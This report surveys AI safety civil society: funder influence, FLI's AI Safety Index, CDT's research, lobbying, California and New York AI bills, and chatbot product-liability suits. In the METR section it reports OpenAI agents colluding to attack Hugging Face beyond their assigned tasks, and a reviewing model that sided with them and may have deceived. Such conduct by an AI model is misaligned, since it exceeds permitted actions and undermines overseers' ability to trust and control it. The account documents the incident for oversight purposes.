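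Evidence that funding draws researchers into AI safety is mixed. Open Philanthropy invited newcomers to apply for technical safety grants in 2025, and wrote in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that it had "seen many researchers switch into safety research". But the funder had an interest in attracting applicants, and its observation does not show why those researchers switched. Public interest in AI was also growing very quickly in the same years. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

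Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is a better example. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Both accounts mention funders, but Saphra and Wiegreffe also point to demand from students, and a leading company's example may matter as much as any grant.

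Researchers can also relabel existing work to fit a funder's call. FLI warned applicants against this in 2018, calling it "fishing for money", and Open Philanthropy became more worried about it after looking at the 2015 grants. To the extent that it happens, funders have less influence than their grant lists suggest, because only the titles of the research change.

Researchers also influence funders. FLI compiled its 2018 list of topics from safety researchers' suggestions, and Musk made his 2015 pledge after researchers signed the letter.

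The third premise has the most careful support. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the people who came to AI safety through effective altruism and related ideas. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities sustain a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment brings in people who hold the community's ideas, and their research and forecasts then support those ideas.

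Ahmed and colleagues also describe how the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, expanded the community in 2022. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt, yet the community was "still going strong". This is some evidence against the idea that money holds the community together, although other donors may have replaced the lost funding. The paper opens with an imagined student who finds AI safety through a reading group and web forums and then takes a job at a technology company. The story mentions no grants. On this account, much of the community's growth comes from people being drawn to the ideas, which funders help spread.

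The study did not aim to measure each donor's share of the field's funding, and it deliberately excluded other communities. Its evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that safety groups share an outlook than for the claim that donors impose it. Few of the people it describes seem to have replied to it directly. One reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with them, mainly complained that the introduction did not make its point clear.

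Researchers interviewed by Transformer offered a more substantial defence of the close-knit culture. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, said it was much easier to judge people he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. These are good reasons for working quickly with friends, but they do not address the worry that friends are bad at spotting one another's mistakes.

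Grant decisions also involve personal ties. In 2015 Open Philanthropy disclosed that one of its staff was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition. The head of one applicant organisation shared a house with two Open Philanthropy analysts. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy and helped assess the results. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for the disclosure, which also shows how small the circle of people involved was.

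Funders within the AI safety community have disagreed about what to support. Open Philanthropy reviewed six policy and strategy projects from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) first round of grants and thought it probably would not have wanted to fund them itself. FLI now supports trade unions and evangelical churches, which has little to do with the research culture Ahmed and colleagues describe. Outside that community, Humanity AI and the European AI & Society Fund base their grant-making on rights and social justice.

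The agenda-setting argument is therefore too strong for civil society as a whole. It is stronger for independent safety research, where Coefficient Giving's decisions can determine which organisations grow. Funders of every outlook also set terms for applicants. FLI directs applicants for its public-engagement grants to its own position on AI so that they can "assess alignment", and Humanity AI favours projects that use openly available models. Such terms affect who applies, and there is little record of the applicants who were rejected or discouraged.

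### How to tell whether a grant made a difference

A funder can easily count the papers its grantees publish, but to tell whether a grant made a difference, it also needs to know whether the work was good, whether the project would have found other money, and what the researchers would have done otherwise. A donor who tops up someone else's programme pays for the lowest-ranked projects that get funded, so the success of the best projects, which would have been funded anyway, is not evidence that the top-up helped.

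Open Philanthropy reviewed whether its 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had paid for projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded, and how those projects were going. When it made the grant, it thought FLI was "very unlikely" to have funded the extra projects without its money. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), it was less sure. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding bar when it decided to contribute, but FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making the other grants smaller. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

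Across the whole round, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought it had probably contributed little to these totals, since the programme would have gone ahead without its support. It rated four projects as especially likely to help the field grow, and considered another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway.

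Some of the effects may have come through Open Philanthropy's adviser on the review panel, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Four of them won grants, and Open Philanthropy believed that none of the four would have got that far without him. His few weeks of reading proposals may have changed the list of winners about half as much as the $1,186,000 did.

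Open Philanthropy's evaluation is unusually frank, but it assessed the funder's own decision after only a year and a half, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication. The evaluation leaves most projects unnamed to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. It also relies on judgement about what would have happened otherwise. FLI had nearly 300 applicants, so it could have compared the weakest successful applicants with the strongest rejected ones several years later, counting how many in each group still worked on AI safety. The groups would have differed slightly in quality, but the comparison would have been more informative than a list of papers.

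The fellowships would suit such a test even better. They are open to students who plan to work on AI existential safety and to current students who would otherwise lack funding for it. FLI reports that its fellows have advanced "critical research" and joined leading institutions. Strong students often do both anyway, so the useful figure would be the number of promising applicants who went into AI safety after FLI turned them down.

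## Research and expert analysis

FLI pays universities for research, but many advocacy bodies also do their own. They design the research and publish it under their own names, usually on questions where they already take a side. It may be a ranking of companies, a legal analysis or a technical experiment. Campaign material often uses the same facts and can look similar, with charts and footnotes.

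Three tests help to distinguish research from advocacy: whether the authors publish how they chose their cases and reached their conclusions, whether other people can check the data, and whether the result could have gone against the authors' position. The last test is the hardest to pass, because a group that would have published the same conclusion whatever it found has only restated its opinion. Motive is deliberately not a test, since a company that reports on the safety of its own product has an interest in the result, just as an advocate does.

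### The AI Safety Index

FLI publishes a report card for AI companies about twice a year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition since November 2024, grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release advanced AI. It uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and whether outsiders can test a model before its release.
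- Current harms (nine) covers scores on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four) covers the written policies in which companies say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous.
- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
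- Information sharing (ten) covers openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on new laws.

FLI's staff collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, news reports and other organisations' benchmarks. They also sent each company 35 questions about subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

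The questionnaire matters most where companies publish little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. For Meta and Google DeepMind, the graders had to rely on survey answers and related documents, such as a harassment policy. New questions covered companies' financial ties to their outside testers, and the final report criticises Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying some of their testers. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted with its internal use of a model, disclosing that the testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

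Seven people assign the grades. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are machine-learning researchers. Yi Zeng is the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode. Each grades only the domains they know and decides how to weight the indicators. FLI converts the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them to get a score for each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

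| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

In the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies scores from 0.37 to 2.64. The best score has hardly changed in a year. Among the eight companies included in both of two later editions, four companies' scores fell and only Meta's rose.

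Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. The graders also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Axios put this criticism in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Some of the decline may come from changes to the index. The number of indicators rose from 33 in summer 2025 to 35 that winter and 37 in 2026. The two newest, on serious incidents and military use, are more likely to lower a company's score than raise it. FLI keeps most indicators the same so that readers can compare editions, but it does not publish what the 2026 grades would have been under the old list.

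### Objections to the grades

The scores depend heavily on judgement. OpenAI scored 2.28, which was 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, so two or three slightly higher marks from individual graders would probably have kept it at a C+. FLI's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place and a C everywhere else.

The graders did not always treat companies alike. Several companies had dropped their bans on military use, but the graders explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. They also differed in how they treated a lack of information about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

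FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent. It argues that discretion lets experts stress what matters most, and that they apply absolute standards rather than ranking companies against one another. This argument would be more convincing if FLI published the individual grades, even without names. Because FLI keeps them confidential, readers cannot tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of very different opinions.

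Another objection is that the index partly measures how much a company discloses, so a careful company that publishes nothing will score badly and a careless one with good documents may score better than it deserves. FLI concedes most of this, saying it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. FLI leaves out spending on protecting models from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its readers, many of whom buy software for businesses, that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use.

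FLI has tried to reduce the problem by choosing indicators for which public evidence shows differences between companies. It also gives graders an explanation of Chinese regulation, so that they do not judge Chinese firms only by how Western companies publish. These steps help make comparisons fairer, but they cannot show what happens inside a company that chooses to disclose nothing.

FLI also campaigns on the subject it grades. When the 2026 edition came out, FLI's Max Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that FLI organised, which calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. On another indicator, a company gets credit for answering FLI's questionnaire.

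These two indicators have a small effect. If graders gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, each would count for one-sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. That could still have changed OpenAI's grade, but it could not have moved a company from an F to a C. It is harder to judge whether a company should lose marks for "information sharing" because it disagrees with a policy proposal, since endorsing a ban reveals a company's opinion but very little about how open it is.

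FLI's main reply is that independent experts assign all the grades, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This separates the scoring from FLI's staff, though FLI still selects the graders, the indicators and the evidence. Some panel members have also taken public positions on AI. Revanur runs an advocacy group, and Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In a comment that FLI published with the results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

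The index easily passes the first test of research. It only partly passes the second, because outsiders can check the evidence but cannot recalculate the averages. The third is a closer call than critics might expect. FLI argues that companies will not make AI safe without outside pressure, so a run of rising grades would have weakened its case. The method allows grades to rise, and Meta's did. But all seven graders could be sincere and independent and still share FLI's view of good practice, in which case a different panel might have given quite different grades.

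Press coverage omits some of these distinctions. The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), an article on the winter 2025 edition, said that three companies had received "some of the worst grades possible" and called the ranking an "existential safety index". The three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each got an overall D in that edition, and existential safety is only one part of the index.

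### CDT's AI Governance Lab

CDT studies companies without grading them. It launched its AI Governance Lab in 2023 under Miranda Bogen, who had worked on measuring and reducing bias in Meta's AI products. Kevin Bankston, the lab's senior adviser, also came from Meta. According to *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they want to move the debate on regulation from abstract ideas to practical detail.

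The 2024 leadership team also included a research fellow, Gabriel Nicholas, and a technologist, Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, according to CDT's *AI Governance Leadership Team and Lab Advisory Committee*. Outside advisers, including the AI auditing researcher Deb Raji, serve in a personal capacity.

The lab examines how companies build and test their systems and then recommends specific changes. CDT's *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise* lists model specifications, training data and evaluation processes among the things it studies. A model specification is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. The lab has also argued that companies should reveal more about safety training, so that outside researchers can understand how developers try to make new models safe.

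In January 2026 CDT published "Risky Business: Advanced AI Companies' Race for Revenue". When promoting the report, CDT (2026) explained that it examines how the market strategies and corporate structures of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI affect product features, safety, data collection and policy positions. Building advanced AI is so expensive that companies are under pressure to find revenue. The report argues that a company that depends on advertising has reasons to maximise the time people spend using its product and the data it collects about them. CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* presents this as a problem for privacy and responsible design.

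In her own essay, *Asking the right questions*, Bogen traced how advertising in chatbots is likely to develop. Advertisers pay most for people who are about to buy something. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot reveals their budget, companions and tastes, far more than a web search shows. The first adverts will probably be clearly separate from the answers. Later the chatbot company might take a commission when a user buys something the chatbot recommended, which would give it a reason to favour the products that pay best. It might also pass users to firms looking for customers. A student who asks how to afford college could end up with a high-interest lender, and the company could still describe this as helpful advice.

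Some evidence already supports this account. Meta has announced that it will use conversations with its chatbot to target adverts, and Google shows adverts in its AI search summaries. Bogen also saw earlier promises about advertising erode while working at Meta. But most of the argument is a forecast based on social media, and chatbots may not follow the same path. A company whose users stop trusting its chatbot will lose the detailed conversations that make its adverts valuable. Bogen mentions that the adverts need users' trust to work, but gives little weight to how that need could restrain companies.

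Bogen argues that subscriptions can lead to addictive products and that government contracts can make a company dependent on the state. But if every source of revenue creates bad incentives, any study of revenue will find some. The claim that advertising leads to longer conversations and more data collection is more useful because it is specific. Researchers could test it by comparing how the same chatbot treats users who see adverts and users who pay to avoid them. CDT also has reason to welcome such checks because it accepts corporate donations.

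### From report to decision

Research reaches legislators most directly through testimony. In January 2026 CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AI needs safeguards for civil rights, privacy and human dignity. She also stressed that the agencies responsible for existing laws must be able to function. Testimony lets a group summarise years of work in a few minutes and answer questions about it, but an appearance at a hearing is by itself weak evidence that the group changed any votes.

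Companies can use research without waiting for a law. CDT says it works directly with them on good practice, and it has written guidance for engineers on making safety tools work equally well across languages. FLI gives each company a list of improvements that would raise its next grade. Meta rose in FLI's index in 2026 partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework. But Meta faced approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the US, so the index may have had little influence on its decision to publish the framework.

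Standards bodies write technical specifications that regulators and buyers can later adopt. They need agreed definitions and ways of checking systems. CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, covered both in a joint report on AI assurance, the practice of checking that an AI system works as intended.

Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries set up, companies voluntarily report how they manage risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Brookings Institution published a study of who reads these reports and what readers want from them. The Future of Life Institute is one such reader, since it uses participation in the scheme as an indicator in its AI Safety Index.

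Other researchers also bring findings to people the original authors don't meet. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper on AI companions and advertising from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, reproduces data from a 2025 CDT report on AI in American schools. Such citations are easy to trace, but they show only that someone found the data useful.

### Research that needs a company's permission

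FLI and CDT work mostly from published material, but answering some questions requires records that only the AI company has. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine part of what had happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its researchers' access to OpenAI. The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had also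 closed that model to its own researchers.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions. METR could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had handled its own inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period METR was allowed to examine as 7 to 13 July. METR says it began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later.

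METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse records too long for three people to read. One of those models had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although a private version for OpenAI contained more than 100. It also commented on emphasis and tone. In return, METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement and disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

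Even under these terms, METR concluded that agents meant to work separately had cooperated on a large scale, and that they had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks.

LessWrong readers disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The same reader praised the researchers and wanted them to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's own account.

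METR admits part of the first complaint. It depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns affected decisions during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. They were unflattering to OpenAI, which counts in METR's favour. The larger weakness is probably the choice of questions, because METR can be completely honest about the questions it covers and still leave out the most important one.

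Companies also decide which incidents outsiders can examine. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. In July it called for independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What non-profits can and cannot study

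Non-profits are well suited to comparing AI companies, because few readers would trust a company's grades for its competitors. Universities can also do it, and Stanford published transparency rankings of AI developers in 2023 and 2024. But university researchers have less reason to repeat the same exercise every six months, and repetition makes changes visible. Small projects can easily fall out of date. When FLI used AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by one researcher, for the 2026 index, the tracker had not had a major update since September 2025, so FLI had to add the newer research itself.

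Non-profits can also study subjects that companies have reasons to avoid discussing in public, such as whether a company's revenue model harms its users. Former employees are especially useful for this research. Bogen, for example, knows how an advertising business makes decisions, and at CDT she can write about it without approval from a company's communications department.

Computing costs prevent some organisations from doing certain research. METR's six-day investigation involved $400,000 of model use, equal to almost 5% of CDT's total spending in 2024. FLI could afford that more easily, but it could not have bought the records or the right to publish them.

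Access to models is the firmer limit on this research. Anyone with a modest budget can test a public model, and FLI draws on several such tests, but outsiders could not query the model most involved in the July attack. To find out why a model misbehaves, researchers may need to see its training data, compare earlier versions and train new ones under different conditions. A non-profit can do this with small models of its own, but the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

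## Policy advocacy, lobbying and lawsuits

A company can ignore a low grade from FLI or a critical report from CDT. To compel one to act, an organisation has to persuade legislators, judges or voters, and US tax law has different rules for efforts to influence each group.

Policy advocacy is any effort to change what governments or companies decide. Lobbying is policy advocacy about specific legislation. Electioneering means supporting or opposing candidates, and litigation means asking a court to settle a dispute under existing law.

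### What a charity may do

CDT's president was engaged in advocacy when she testified to a House committee about safeguards for AI. Whether such testimony also counts as lobbying depends on whether the committee requested it in writing. A charity that answers a committee's written request for advice is not lobbying, even if it gives an opinion on a bill, but it would be lobbying if it offered the same opinion uninvited.

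The tax rules treat voters as a legislature when they decide a ballot measure, so a charity that urges people to vote against a local data centre is lobbying, which it may do within limits. It may not campaign for or against candidates at all. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, FLI praised voters for choosing candidates who "ran on regulating AI". It would have put its tax status at risk if it had published that sentence a week earlier and named the candidates.

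A charity can spend as much as it likes on lawsuits, which are not lobbying because judges are not legislators. But if CHT's staff mention a court case while asking a senator to vote for a chatbot bill, that conversation is lobbying.

By default, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a phrase that nobody has defined precisely. Most charities can instead choose a formula that lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 of charitable expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go on appeals to the general public. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it overspends by a wide margin over four years.

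Charities can do much useful work without using up any of their lobbying allowance, such as commenting on proposed regulations or publishing a balanced analysis of a bill. They may not support candidates at all, so money for elections often goes through a super PAC instead. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided that it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them.

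### How much the two sides spend on lobbying

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Specialised AI companies spent far less. But OpenAI's lobbying spending rose by nearly 70% that year and Anthropic's more than quadrupled, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

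| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million or $16.62 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million |

The lower figure for Alphabet comes from Bloomberg. The higher one, which Raw Story reports along with Microsoft's, comes from Issue One, a non-profit that tracks money in politics. Both Alphabet figures are based on public filings, so they probably differ because Bloomberg and Issue One count different registrants as part of the company.

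FLI disclosed about $450,000 in federal lobbying through the law firm Dentons across all filings up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, a compilation of lobbying records. The $401,201 in its 2024 tax return covers a single year and uses a different definition. Based on CDT's 2024 spending, the tax formula would cap its lobbying at roughly $590,000, though CDT may have spent less. Even if CDT and FLI both lobbied up to their legal maximum, Meta alone would outspend them by more than 16 to one.

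The gap is probably somewhat smaller on AI itself, because companies report one total for lobbying on all subjects. Google's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, and Apple's on patents and its App Store, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). But federal filings leave out lobbying in the states, which have passed most of the AI laws.

Company spending on lobbying was still rising in 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* reports that eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of the year, about 10% more than in the first half of 2025. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, its highest quarterly total so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

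### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it or helping a legislator develop it. The non-profits Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

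OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Some developers of open models feared they would be liable for what other people did with their work. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and so did Elon Musk.

Before the final vote, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense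 of security.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended rules based mainly on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several trade associations opposed it. OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode that summer, asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal arrangements or the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

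SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions even later in the process. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025 with support from Encode and other safety advocates, over the objections of technology trade groups and investors. It would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed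 it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought most of the text into line with SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it. If a safety group asks only for published plans, a company may agree to supply them in exchange for immunity, which would leave the public less protected than before despite the additional documents.

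The provisions that survived in California and New York concern disclosure, while those that were dropped would have let someone stop a release or increased what a company had to pay after a disaster. The non-profits still seem to have won more than a token concession, because under SB 53 a developer can be fined for ignoring the safety policy it has published. Before that, no California law written for the purpose stopped a developer from abandoning its policy. But each company still writes its own policy, so it decides how strict the requirements are.

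### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It would be the easiest way for companies to undo SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since a single federal law could override dozens of state laws.

In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large tax-and-spending bill. Eight of the biggest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, according to Minkin's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to one in July to remove the ban. *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that Senate Republicans had raised last-minute objections.

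Safety groups and rights groups both opposed the ban on state AI laws, for different reasons. FLI and Encode wanted states to be free to regulate catastrophic risk, while CDT wanted to protect state rules on matters such as discrimination and privacy. Because the ban threatened all of these laws, the groups could oppose it without agreeing on which danger was worse.

It is less clear how much credit non-profits deserve for the ban's defeat. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors, who had their own powers to defend, also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose opposition was decisive, was worried about her state's protection for musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Non-profits helped make the ban controversial, but a 99 to one vote usually means that senators from both parties had several reasons to oppose it.

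In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Bloomberg Government notes that a lasting national standard would need an act of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz was preparing a bill to create one. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz's founders aimed to use the 2026 elections to block state rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

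The alliance between safety groups and rights groups could break if Congress proposed a strong federal law on catastrophic risk that also overrode state rules on biased hiring software. Such a law might satisfy a safety group, but for a rights group it would be close to the worst possible outcome.

### Suing over the design of chatbots

Legislation usually protects people from future harm, while lawsuits can also compensate people who have already been harmed and do not require a legislative majority. *Policy in Action*, from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), says that CHT has "helped launch" cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. Lawyers such as those at the Tech Justice Law Project represent the families who are suing, while CHT contributes technical and policy expertise and explains the cases to the public.

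In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company and had rehired its founders.

Her lawyers relied on product liability, the body of law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. A claim over what a chatbot told a teenager runs into free-speech protections, while a claim over its design depends on whether the company built the product with reasonable care. The alleged defects in these cases include weak age checks, characters that present themselves as human, and a lack of safeguards for users who talk about self-harm. On this theory, the harmful conversation is evidence of a defect, much as a crash is evidence of bad brakes.

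Claims about a chatbot's design are difficult because the design reaches the user almost entirely through words. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case proceed, with Google still a defendant. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that the output was speech.

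The ruling was important, but it came early in the case. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Other courts are also free to disagree with her. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements spared the families a trial but also meant that no appeal court would review the legal theory in those cases.

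In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more suits against the company followed that November.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December it announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject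 to court approval.

For people with unresolved claims, the filing has several consequences:

- It automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company. Injury and death claims can still go to trial later, but in a district court and usually only with the bankruptcy court's permission.
- Most injured people rank as unsecured creditors, behind any lender with a claim on specific assets. The winning bid is smaller than the company's stated debts, so they may receive only part of what a court awards them, unless insurance covers the rest.
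- A buyer in a bankruptcy sale normally takes the assets free of old claims. The product can therefore continue while the people it allegedly harmed pursue what is left of the seller.
- The pause does not normally protect other defendants. Plaintiffs who can show that Google shares responsibility still have a defendant that can pay.

Families who settled in January are in a better position if they have already received their money, because creditors can usually reclaim only payments from the 90 days before a bankruptcy. Any unpaid part of a settlement would become one more claim against the estate.

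State governments have more freedom to act because the automatic pause does not stop them from enforcing safety and consumer laws, although it limits their ability to collect money. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and users' data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the coalition was reserving its rights and had not yet objected.

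The company attributes its bankruptcy first to the cost of developing and running the service and second to lawsuits, which weakens the case for calling it a victory for the litigation. The lawsuits probably did affect the product, however. In late 2025, with several cases pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a change that mattered more to children still using the app than any payment from the estate.

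### Autonomous weapons

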